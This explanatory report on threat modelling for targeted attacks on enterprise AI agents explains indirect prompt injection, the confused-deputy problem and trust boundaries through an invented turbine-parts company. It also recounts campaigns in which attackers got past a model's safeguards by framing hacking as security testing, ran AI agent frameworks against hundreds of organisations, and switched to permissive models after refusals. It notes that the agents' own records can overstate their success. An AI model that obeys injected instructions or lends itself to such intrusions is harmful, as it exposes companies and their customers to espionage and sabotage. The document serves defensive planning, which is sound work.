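# Threat modelling for targeted attacks on enterprise AI: espionage, sabotage and persistent access in agent systems

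## How enterprise agent systems work and what a threat model is

Companies have begun to connect language models to their mail, code repositories and purchasing systems, and to let them act there. A language model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools is called an *agent*. An agent that can open a company's contracts and send its mail is useful to staff, but an intruder who manages to steer it can use the same access. Threat modelling for agent systems means working out in advance what the company owns that an attacker would want, who that attacker might be, which routes lead there through the agents, and what the company will do about each route.

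The demanding case is a targeted attack, in which a capable, well-funded attacker picks one organisation and keeps attacking it. The attacker may want to copy data (espionage), damage the correctness or availability of data, code or operations (sabotage), or keep a way in for later (persistent access).

### What an agent system consists of

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox. In its January request for industry comments on agent security, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. This software, or *harness* for short, supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory, credentials and permissions.

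The harness does much of what people attribute to "the AI". When an agent sends an email, the model only produces a short piece of structured text specifying a tool, the recipient and the message. The harness parses that text, ideally checks it against the agent's permissions, and calls the mail system. It then adds the mail system's response, as text, to what the model has already received and runs the model again. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it.

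A *connector* links an agent to another system, such as mail, a code store or a customer database, so that the agent's tools can act there. Many agents also have *memory*, text that they store and read again in later sessions. A *retrieval store* is a searchable collection of documents. The software typically splits each document into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning. When a question comes in, the software fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and the harness adds them to the model's input.

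Every connector needs a login. The *agent identity* is the account, key or token under which an agent acts in other systems. Six government agencies note in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) that agents use such credentials to authenticate to services and to one another. Some companies let the agent use the login of the employee making the request. Others give it its own account, which often has more access than any single employee's.

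*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides the system slightly differently, treating planning and the messages between agents as separate components. Planning is mostly the model writing out intermediate steps, which then become part of its input. Messages between agents matter once a company runs several agents, because one agent's output becomes another's input.

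### One task, followed through the system

A *trust boundary* is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that the company trusts to different degrees. An ordinary office request crosses many of them. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of an agent that users direct through instant messages, divides an agent's operation into initialization, input, inference, decision and execution. The description below follows the same order.

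Suppose a buyer asks an agent to find the quotation a supplier emailed on Tuesday, compare it with last year's contract price, and draft a reply.

1. Before the buyer types anything, the harness loads its standing instructions, its permissions and its plugins. Other companies wrote some of that code. The boundary lies between the company and its software suppliers.
2. The buyer types the request. The harness has to establish who is asking and what that person may ask for, so a boundary lies between the user and the harness.
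3. The harness adds notes from memory, for instance that this buyer wants prices in euros. Some earlier session produced the note, possibly from a document that nobody remembers. The boundary lies between that session and this one.
4. The harness sends the assembled text to the model, which in many companies runs on a provider's servers. Company data crosses into the provider's systems, and the provider's output crosses back. This happens again on every turn of the loop.
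5. The model's output calls for a mail search. The harness runs it through the mail connector under the agent identity, and the mail system has to decide what that identity may see. The supplier's message and its attachment then enter the model's input. An outsider wrote them, and this is the widest gap in trust that the task contains.
6. A search of the retrieval store brings back passages from last year's contract. Everybody who can file a document in that store can, in effect, write to the model's input, so a boundary lies between those authors and the agent.
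7. The model produces a command to save a draft. Up to this point text from several authors has only been lying side by side. Now the harness turns a product of that mixture into an action, and crosses from text into a system that executes commands.
8. The buyer reads the draft and sends it. The message leaves the company, and a person stands at the boundary. In many deployments the agent sends the message itself.

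The company could easily rank these authors by authority. Chu gives the usual order as developer, operator, user and then environment, which is everything an agent reads from outside through its tools. Most agents do not enforce this ranking. Their harnesses feed tool results back into planning as if they were authoritative, an error that Chu calls *principal trust inversion* and identifies as the root cause of every tool-layer attack surveyed. Only one person classified the surveyed papers, without a second coder, so it is safer to read "every" as "most". Step 5 of the walk-through above shows the mechanism, with the supplier's letter arriving in the same input as the buyer's request.

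Plugins make an agent system harder to map. Deng and colleagues describe OpenClaw as a small trusted core surrounded by third-party extensions. They find that the boundary between the two is expanded and partly ambiguous, because the core loads plugins without strict integrity checks and accepts responses from outside services without verifying them.

Chu also argues that a control that inspects only one layer cannot detect an attack whose payload lies entirely in another. The proof is short and follows almost entirely from the definitions, since a control assumed never to inspect the retrieval store cannot detect a tampered document there. The result is still a useful warning for anyone who assumes a mail filter is enough to protect an agent.

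### Instructions and data in one stream

Older software had a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, a visitor types database commands into a form field meant for a surname, and a carelessly written program passes them to the database as commands. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why the same fix does not work for prompt injection. Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command and the surname separately and the database never interprets the surname as a command. A model has no separate channel for data, so the harness joins the standing instructions, the request and the supplier's letter into one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model predicts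 a likely next token from all of it.

*Prompt injection* exploits this weakness by making untrusted text in the input work as an instruction. In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker does this without interacting with the agent directly, by hiding instructions in content that the agent will read later. The model then follows them as if its user had given them. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs against the requirements of a job, and one applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview. If the model complies, the applicant has manipulated the result without any access to the recruiter's system beyond the right to apply.

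*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced and named indirect prompt injection. Most earlier work on adversarial prompts had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an application that fetches web pages or mail also lets strangers supply text to the model, and they compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

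Model developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each stretch of text in a label that gives its role (system instructions, user, tool output). They train the model to give system instructions the most authority and tool output the least. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how models represent these labels internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each label and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's activations. Because the words were identical, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a model with public weights. When they removed the labels, the classifier still assigned text to the role it sounded like. When they attached wrong labels, the style of the text affected the result more than the label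 did. They report that in other models too, a passage that reads like a user's request is classified as one even when the harness has marked it as tool output.

So David C's statement that a model makes no distinction between data and instructions goes slightly too far. The label does leave a trace, but the style of the text leaves the same kind of trace, and an outsider controls the style. The two accounts differ more on whether the problem can be fixed. Ye and colleagues attribute it to how present models represent roles, which later models might do better. They also suspect that current defences work largely by recognising known attacks. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection, and warns against products that claim to stop it. A company choosing its controls this year doesn't need to settle that dispute, because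 on either account it has to plan for an agent that sometimes follows instructions from someone it shouldn't obey.

### The confused deputy

How bad that is depends on what the agent has permission to do. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the classic description of the problem, tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler (a program that translates source code) and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its own system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory. The billing records were stored there too. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

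Every component had worked as its programmers intended. According to Hardy, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer who started it and the operators who licensed it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. This made it a *confused deputy*, a trusted program that is tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, unforgeable references that name a file and carry the permission to write to it. The customer would then give the compiler a reference to a file the customer was allowed to write to, and a file name alone would not open anything.

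An agent acts with whatever authority the company attached to its identity, but it takes requests from employees and reads text from outsiders who may not have that authority. This exposes it to the confused deputy problem, in which a program is led to use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Prompt injection is one way to cause this, but an ordinary request can be enough. For example, an employee who can't open the salary files can ask an assistant for the average pay in another department and get an answer, because the assistant's account has access to those files.

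David C proposes treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy", a problem that differs in one respect from the one at Tymshare. The compiler's author knew whose authority the program should use for each write, but the system offered no way to specify it. In an agent, the model's output depends on the whole mixture of texts it receives, and often nobody can tell afterwards which author a given command came from. Hardy's remedy can therefore limit what an agent is able to reach, but it cannot ensure that the agent acts for the right party within those limits. David C concludes that designers should assess an agent's tools as if the attacker had direct access to them.

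### Four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners, defines threat modelling as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". The result is a *threat model*, a structured account of what the company protects, from whom, how an attack could proceed, and what the company does about it. Most practitioners now organise the work around four questions that the security engineer Adam Shostack developed between 2006 and 2014. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains the wording of each.

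The answer to "What are we working on?" is a picture of the system, often a diagram of its parts and the data that flows between them. For an agent system, the eight steps above would be a first draft. Shostack objects to the common wording "What are we building?" because it suggests that the team must analyse everything that exists before it may proceed. "Working on" limits the analysis to the part that is changing now, where mistakes are still easy to correct. This suits agent systems, which change every time somebody adds a connector.

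Shostack concedes that this approach misses some threats that appear only when one looks at how separate parts combine. He accepts this because the wider the view, the smaller the share of findings a team can act on. This trade-off is harder to accept for agents than for most software. Chu observes that an agent can cause harm through a series of actions that the company authorised individually. An agent that connects mail, contracts and payments also joins parts that different teams own, so somebody has to look at the whole system at least once.

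The question "What can go wrong?" is deliberately plain so that finance clerks and engineers can both answer it. Teams that want more structure can use checklists such as STRIDE or models of attack stages. The question "What are we going to do about it?" has four kinds of answer: a company can reduce a risk, remove it by dropping the feature, transfer it through insurance or a contract, or accept it. Because prompt injection can't yet be reliably prevented, any accurate threat model of an agent will include some accepted risk, and it helps to record who accepted it.

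The last question is "Did we do a good job?" The Manifesto's wording is "a good enough job", which suits a team on its first attempt. Shostack, who helped write the Manifesto, finds that version weaker over the long run because "good enough" is hard to define. His own wording, "a good job", covers both whether the work was effective and whether it was worth the time.

### How a targeted attack differs from an opportunistic one

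Most attacks on the internet are opportunistic. The NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016) describes un-targeted attackers as going after as many devices, services or users as possible, without caring who the victim is. A company can defend itself fairly well against these attackers by being a little harder to break into than others, because they move on to easier targets.

A targeted attack is aimed at a particular organisation, either because the attacker has a specific interest in it or because somebody has paid for the work. The NCSC notes that the groundwork alone can take months. The most capable attackers of this type are called *advanced persistent threats*. According to NIST, they pursue their objectives repeatedly over an extended period and adapt to the defender's efforts to resist.

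Repetition changes the arithmetic. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is then

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If $p = 1\%$, an invented value, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, and about a 95% chance in three hundred. A control that stops 99 attempts in 100 is therefore excellent against a stranger who tries once, but it mostly just delays somebody who can try every working day for a year.

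Real attempts are not independent, because both sides can learn from them. The attacker learns something about the system from a bounced message, an automatic reply or an odd answer from an agent, and $p$ rises. The defender can learn from failed attempts too. David C expects that an attacker will usually have to refine an injection before it works, so failed tool calls in an agent's logs may show an attack in its early stages. The delay that a control causes is useful only if the company reads those logs.

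Targeted and untargeted attacks can look the same at first. According to the NCSC, attackers generally begin with openly available tools even when they have better ones, and it is often difficult to say accurately which threats a particular organisation faces. A company seldom gets proof that somebody has singled it out, so it has to judge whether it is a likely target from what it owns.

### An invented company

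Varnholt Turbine Components does not exist. It serves from here on as the worked example, and all details about it are made up.

Varnholt makes blades and vanes for gas turbines. It has 900 employees at two sites and sells to four large turbine manufacturers. It runs three agents.

| Agent | Reads | Does without approval | Needs a person's approval for | Agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail and document assistant | The user's mailbox and calendar, the shared document store, web pages | Drafts replies, sends mail inside the company, files documents | Mail to outside addresses | The login of the employee who asks |
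| Coding agent | Code repositories, issue tracker, public software packages and their documentation | Changes code on a separate branch, installs packages and runs tests on the build server | Merging into the main branch (one engineer) | One service account for all software teams |
| Procurement agent | Purchasing mailbox, supplier portals, contracts, stock levels | Requests quotations, places orders of up to €20,000 with approved suppliers, updates delivery dates | Larger orders, new suppliers, changes of bank details | Its own account in the resource-planning system |

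The assistant and the procurement agent share one retrieval store of about 400,000 documents, and any employee can add to it. The assistant keeps a memory for each employee, and the procurement agent keeps one for each supplier. Employees can ask the assistant to pass a purchase request on to the procurement agent.

Varnholt depends on several other companies. A cloud provider hosts its mail and documents and sells it the assistant. A small software firm built the procurement agent and runs it on its own servers. The coding agent is a commercial product that works on an outside code-hosting service and downloads packages from a public registry. All three agents use models from one model provider. An IT contractor maintains the network and holds administrator rights. An alloy foundry, a forging company and a coating shop exchange drawings, quotations and delivery notes with Varnholt by mail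 and through the portals.

Its management names three assets as the most valuable:

- The designs of the next generation of cooled blades, together with the process settings for their heat-resistant coating. They lie in the engineering folders of the shared document store.
- The machine programs and inspection limits that determine how the plant cuts a blade and whether the finished part passes. They lie in the code repositories.
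- The purchasing records: approved suppliers, their bank details, material certificates and open orders. They lie in the resource-planning system.

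## Who attacks, what they want and what they can spend

Varnholt's management ranked the company's assets by what their loss would cost Varnholt, but an attacker ranks them by their value to the attacker, and the two rankings can differ a good deal. Someone trying to reach one of the turbine manufacturers through Varnholt may care about none of the three assets and still read every mailbox. Varnholt can use an attacker's aim to guess which agent they would try to steer, and their means (money, people, time and knowledge) to guess how long they would keep trying.

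### What attackers want

A case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) resembles Varnholt's situation. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking operator and others using its Claude models for espionage against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and links it to Midnight Blizzard, a name for a Russian state espionage group. The victims included at least two makers of drone components, whose mailboxes the group copied in bulk. The group also stole the complete development kit for a drone vision system, then spent several days working out the system's architecture, parts list and suppliers, and the details of an unannounced product.

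Component makers are roughly similar to Varnholt. The group got in mainly by phishing for cloud mail logins, a common method that works whether or not the victim uses AI. But an assistant that already reads mail and engineering folders would save such an intruder much of the work of sorting through them.

AI assets are a separate target. An ordinary company seldom owns a model worth stealing, but it does own the keys its agents use to call a provider's model. Anthropic also describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They obtained one victim's AI keys through its software vendors and used one of those keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Those requests would have looked like the victim's own to the model provider.

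Model developers have more to lose. According to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP*, the security company CrowdStrike thinks China-linked groups that attack technology firms are probably after AI capabilities, as well as intellectual property and access to the firms' customers. Attackers can copy some capabilities without breaking in. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports Anthropic's claim that operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training Alibaba's own models, with nearly three million exchanges a day at the peak.

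Attackers also use AI software to reach other systems. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that UNC6780, a group also called TeamPCP, had begun to attack AI environments and the software packages they depend on. The group then tried to move from there into the wider network for ransomware and extortion. This finding is probably more relevant to a company like Varnholt, which runs plenty of software around the models it uses but has no model of its own.

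An enterprise that uses a provider's model relies on that provider's security. On 4 December the Financial Times reported, citing unspecified "security reviews", that the models of Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to sophisticated attacks by state-backed hackers. In a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), Anthropic replied that the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, and that the company deliberately publishes little about its controls. OpenAI and RAND had not answered Reuters. A reviewer without access can't confirm or rule out secret controls, so the Financial Times report is weak evidence of how good the defences are. It is still enough reason not to assume that a model provider is safe from state-backed hackers.

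An attacker who wants to do damage later needs technical knowledge of the target as well as access to it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intrusion at an Israeli food producer, where somebody switched valves in a refrigeration system to manual and held them open until liquid carbon dioxide destroyed the compressors. Sending the command was easy, but knowing which valve positions would ruin a compressor took refrigeration engineering knowledge that few attackers have. The sabotage software fast16, with core components from 2005, is an extreme case because its makers understood nuclear weapon design well enough to corrupt selected simulations of it.

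Varnholt keeps the equivalent knowledge in its own documents and repositories, so a saboteur would have to read those first and in the early weeks would look exactly like a spy. An intruder may also find a way to disrupt operations without looking for one. The ShinyHunters affiliates wanted data, but they claimed that at one energy company they could control the charging current of car chargers in customers' homes.

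Other attackers compromise a victim only to reach someone else. After breaking into one software provider, an affiliate took data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers. GTG-20006 compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests, among them Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. Varnholt exchanges drawings and quotations with four large turbine manufacturers, whose staff presumably open what it sends them. The rule that a person must approve the assistant's outgoing mail therefore protects Varnholt's customers as well as its secrets.

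### The 2025 precedent

Most of these aims are old, but since 2025 attackers have been able to hand much more of the labour to a machine. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a campaign in which operators used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, the operators got past the model's safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work.

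hi-tech.ua's *Chinese hackers carried out the first-ever AI cyber espionage*, which gives Anthropic's name for the group, GTG-1002, describes what was left for people to do. After the model had found a weakness and prepared a way to use it, an operator looked over the result for two to ten minutes and let the attack go ahead. An operator also approved the final removal of data. The 80 to 90% therefore measures labour, and most of the authority stayed with the remainder.

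The attackers succeeded "in a small number of cases", according to *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China*, an Associated Press report in The Independent. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state with high confidence. No independent agency had confirmed the attribution when the news broke, and the Chinese embassy in Washington called it unfounded speculation.

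### ARTEX and the Vapor Panda campaign

GTG-1002's operators had built their own framework, but a year later attackers could download one called ARTEX. A developer known as Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 as a harness for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Shivam describes how it works in *ARTEX explained*. The operator states a target and an objective in ordinary language, and the software divides the objective into tasks. Several agents then carry out the tasks with existing security tools, choosing each step based on the results of the last. ARTEX contains no model, so the operator connects one from any of several companies. The developer took the code down on 8 October after reports of attacks, but copies and a commercial version still circulate.

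CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (29 October 2026) describes the best-known campaign. Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a China-linked espionage group it has tracked since 2021. For 11 days from 17 October, the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries from a single controller, the server that directs the agents. The main model was DeepSeek, from China, and CrowdStrike could not identify a second one. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* lists foreign ministries, US defence and semiconductor companies, and telecoms providers among the targets.

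Counts of the successful attacks differ. CrowdStrike's report confirms that the group was active inside nine organisations after breaking in, and had installed a backdoor called BloodAlchemy. The company also saw the group trying common passwords across many accounts at 12 or more others. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company told CyberScoop that about 140 targets, or roughly 70%, were compromised. This figure combines confirmed break-ins with cases where CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that an intrusion succeeded.

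CrowdStrike had an unusual view of the campaign because the controller intermittently exposed the group's tools, target files and agent transcripts. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the news coverage Bot Mutiny draws on cites confirmation from a victim or a government. In November Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on adversaries, told Korean reporters that some attacks on diplomatic and foreign policy organisations in Korea had succeeded, but he did not name the organisations (Korea JoongAng Daily, *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*). Nine is a safer figure than 140, which may be too high if CrowdStrike relied partly on the agents' own records, since those can overstate success.

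A person stayed in charge throughout. The transcripts show the operator giving instructions in Chinese at decision points. For example, the operator told the agents to extract administrators' passwords and list which machines ran security software. In one case the operator asked for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's own sensor.

An intrusion at a Greek government body shows how the operator and the agent divided the work. The operator supplied a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory, with authentication keys that the organisation had probably never changed, and another key that the operator said came from a mail leak in May 2024. The agent used the old keys to make itself an administrator's token and read mailboxes. It then found remote-access settings in a user's sent mail and reached the internal network. The operator contributed a store of old stolen material and the knowledge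 of where to use it, which an attacker can't download with the framework.

The agents followed "multiple attack paths in parallel" and switched to another when one failed, according to CrowdStrike, as quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. Meyers put hands-on hacking at up to 40 commands an hour and ARTEX at more than 1,500. That is nearly forty times as many commands, but many of them lead nowhere, so the gain in results may be smaller.

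The skill of these attackers is disputed. In iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group called the campaign a warning shot from "skids", slang for people who run tools that others wrote. He said there was no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved. Meyers considers Vapor Panda an already sophisticated group that can now attack hundreds of organisations at once. The individual techniques were familiar, which supports Nambiar, but the Greek case required preparation that a casual user of the tool would not have done. The disagreement matters less to a defender than it seems to, because a foreign ministry can still lose its mail to a familiar technique.

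Microsoft attributed a separate ARTEX campaign to Storm-0940, a China-aligned group that reached customers of the software company ConnectWise. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that the group sometimes gained privileged cloud access in under three hours. The security company Kaspersky described Chinese-speaking operators who used a similar framework, CyberStrikeAI, against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. They broke in by hand, waited two weeks, and then let an agent take over, which reached the accounts that control the whole network in three to four days. Kaspersky's researchers say these attacks are not fundamentally harder to detect, because the agent performs the same actions on the victim's machines as human intruders do.

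### The report on US agencies

On 4 December the New York Times reported, citing US officials, that hackers tied to China are suspected of using ARTEX to breach several US government agencies. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* separates the cases, though Reuters' summary, which mentions sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI, sounds like it describes a single large breach. The newspaper linked ARTEX to suspected intrusions into the FBI's National Crime Information Center and into Agriculture Department systems. Earlier reporting had described a breach of an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information. An official told the Associated Press that this breach involved no classified material.

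Investigators have not established whether the hackers took anything particularly sensitive. The FBI's alert on ARTEX, issued on 13 November, did not connect the tool to these breaches or attribute them to China, and Beijing denies involvement. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* adds that it is unclear whether the activity differed from the opportunistic probing seen in earlier campaigns. The claim therefore rests on what officials told one newspaper. In a public alert the same week as the FBI's, the US cybersecurity agency CISA made the narrower claim that it increasingly sees attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks.

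### What an attack now costs

The best figures on the cost of an attack come from criminals who secured their servers badly. The security company Check Point found ten ARTEX installations that exposed their whole databases, including the operators' instructions. In one operation, two installations spent about two weeks attacking ten services that distribute iPhone apps unofficially. According to Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026), the operator mostly asked about progress and which target was closest to being breached. The agents processed about 36 billion tokens, and Check Point estimates that the models cost 700 to 1,500 dollars.

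That works out at 2 to 4 cents per million tokens. In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the planning agents consumed about 1.4 billion input tokens, which would cost between 27 and 58 dollars at that price. The estimate is rough, because it leaves out the agents that carried out the plans and because prices vary with the model. Even if the true cost was ten times higher, a teenager could afford it, let alone an intelligence service.

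The yield was poor, however. The agents collected more than 300 signing certificates with their passwords, but only three were usable, and each of those cost $230 to $500 in model fees. In another operation, they took more than 190,000 logins for a game, of which about 3.3% still worked in a sample. A third operator set them to steal cryptocurrency. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that the agents produced 400,791 messages and 230 security findings in that campaign but earned nothing. They sometimes mistook a successful API response for a successful theft.

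Model fees are also only part of an attacker's costs. Someone has to choose the target, judge whether the stolen data is genuine and turn it into money or intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* describes an attacker who used ARTEX to break into several South Korean financial firms this autumn, then had to ask Claude where to sell the data. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably one person based in China. Two of the firms reported breaches affecting 25,000 and 40,000 people.

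Estimates of how many people work this way need similar care. Check Point counted 1,608 live ARTEX consoles open to the internet. The scanning company Censys counted 1,465, but Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that about 650 of those sit in two blocks of identically configured hosting, leaving about 815 that look distinct. Some of these presumably belong to legitimate testers, but neither company can count consoles behind a firewall.

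### What a controlled trial found

Threat reports describe attackers who were caught, and their writers choose the striking cases. Anthropic says its cases are not typical. The reports also don't show what the same people would have managed without AI. A randomised trial can compare results with and without AI. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran one at RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

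The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, ranging from novices to people with technical training but no expert attackers. Half had access to leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest worked without AI. The tasks covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They formed three complete attack chains, each with a series of questions from first steps to final goal.

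AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed a whole chain, at any skill level. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. AI helped novices most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that people learned enough from the model, or were encouraged enough by using it, to get started.

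A non-significant result does not show that the effect is zero, especially in a group this small. Suppose that half the participants had been novices (an invented split), with about 39 in each arm. If roughly half of them finished, the 95% margin of error on the difference in completion rates would be about 22 points either way. An effect of 18 points or less would fall within that margin. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a very large benefit to novices than against a smaller but still useful one.

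The trial's participants also had to carry out the attack themselves with a model's help, an arrangement the ARTEX operators no longer use. ARTEX gives the model tools and lets it carry out the attack. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of that half had to follow up three times or more. Check Point saw Claude Opus 5.5 refuse an operator too, but the operator switched to a more permissive model. The models in the trial were also about a year older than those in the autumn campaigns.

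The evidence from the trial and the campaigns is fairly consistent if the trial is about skill and the campaigns are about labour. The chat assistants of 2025 did not reliably turn novices into intruders. The agent frameworks of 2026 let people who can already run an intrusion run many more, and let less skilled people run some poorly executed ones cheaply.

### Does a company like Varnholt need to plan for a state?

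Many companies assume that they don't, and their reasoning used to be sound. Intelligence services have a limited number of skilled people, a targeted attack occupies some of them for months, and a maker of turbine blades is less interesting than a ministry of defence. In general, an attack is worthwhile if its chance of success $p$ times the value $V$ of the result exceeds its cost $C$. The least valuable target worth attacking then has the value

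$$V^* = \frac{C}{p}.$$

In an invented example, an attack that costs €60,000 in skilled labour and succeeds one time in five is worthwhile only if success is worth more than €300,000. If agents cut the cost to €3,000 and the success rate falls to one in twenty, the threshold falls to €60,000. The attacks fail more often, but many more companies are worth attacking. For a state, the value of success, $V$, depends more on its priorities than on money, but its skilled labour is also scarce.

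The shift in Vapor Panda's targets fits this prediction. CrowdStrike says the group used to target governments, think tanks, and energy and extractive companies, and that with ARTEX it added pharmaceutical, semiconductor, nuclear and defence organisations. Some of the groundwork also takes less effort now. Google has seen attackers ask models for large enterprises' departmental hierarchies and relationships with other companies, which helps them write convincing messages to the right person. A query like this about a turbine manufacturer could well return Varnholt's name.

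The case is incomplete, however, because a competent attempt to break in has become cheap but sustained attention from skilled people is still expensive. The cheap attacks on record mostly exploit known weaknesses and old credentials at many organisations at once. To attack through Varnholt's procurement agent, somebody would have to learn what the agent reads, what it may order and who checks it, and none of these campaigns shows an attacker doing that kind of work at 200 companies in 11 days. Most of the organisations CrowdStrike lists are also still obvious targets for a state.

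Varnholt should therefore expect a state-linked group to probe its systems, even if its business seems uninteresting. Whether the group then stays depends on what it finds. The company sorts possible attackers into four levels. Varnholt is fictional, and the budgets below are invented figures that serve as its planning assumptions.

| Level | Real attacker of this kind | People, time and money assumed | What Varnholt expects them to want |
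|---|---|---|---|
| Lone operator | The attacker of the South Korean financial firms | One person, two weeks, €2,000 | Data to sell, AI keys |
| Criminal crew | The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Five people, two months, €50,000 | Ransom, altered bank details, data of Varnholt's customers |
| State-linked group with many targets | Vapor Panda | One operator for part of a month, backed by a stock of old stolen credentials; €200,000 | Blade designs, a way into the turbine manufacturers |
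| State service with Varnholt as a priority | The makers of fast16 | Dozens of people including turbine engineers, several years, many millions of euros | Designs and coating settings, or quiet changes to machine programs |

The levels describe an attacker's resources, which Varnholt can't infer from an attack in progress. Anthropic's investigators found lone criminals, a hacktivist and a state operator all running campaigns that would have taken teams a year earlier, and concluded that an operation's sophistication no longer shows who is behind it. Previously unknown software flaws were once a fair sign of a well-funded attacker, but they are becoming a weaker one. Google has high confidence that criminals used AI to find and exploit such a flaw, and Anthropic describes a group that included Chinese undergraduates and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month.

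Varnholt decides to build its defences against the state-linked group with many targets. It accepts that a service that made the company a priority would probably get in somewhere, so against that attacker it will spend its money on noticing the intrusion early and being able to restore correct machine programs. The managing director signs the decision because it leaves a risk to the company's most valuable designs that no one in the IT department has the authority to accept.

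## Entry through content, exposed services and stolen agent credentials

The state-linked group that Varnholt is planning for could reach the company's agents directly in three ways. It could place text where an agent will read it, exploit an ordinary software flaw in the service that runs the agent, or log in with the agent's key. Researchers have measured injected text most closely, but the attackers who got into McKinsey and two unnamed companies in 2026 used software flaws and a leaked key.

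### Text that an agent will read

Anyone who can write to Varnholt's purchasing mailbox can put text into the procurement agent's input, but an attacker has to know roughly what the agent does with its mail to gain anything from this. An injected instruction to change a supplier's bank details would fail, because a person has to approve that change. A new delivery date or a €19,000 order from an approved supplier would go through. An outsider doesn't know these limits at first, but suppliers know some of them from experience. A few ordinary enquiries would also show how quickly replies arrive and whether a person writes them.

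Auditors collect the same knowledge with permission. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits examined Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant made by the AI company Perplexity. The auditors first separated two zones of trust, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. They then looked at the tools that move data between the zones, such as those that fetch a page or search the browsing history, and found where an injection could reach private data. A patient attacker could probably work out much of this from product documentation.

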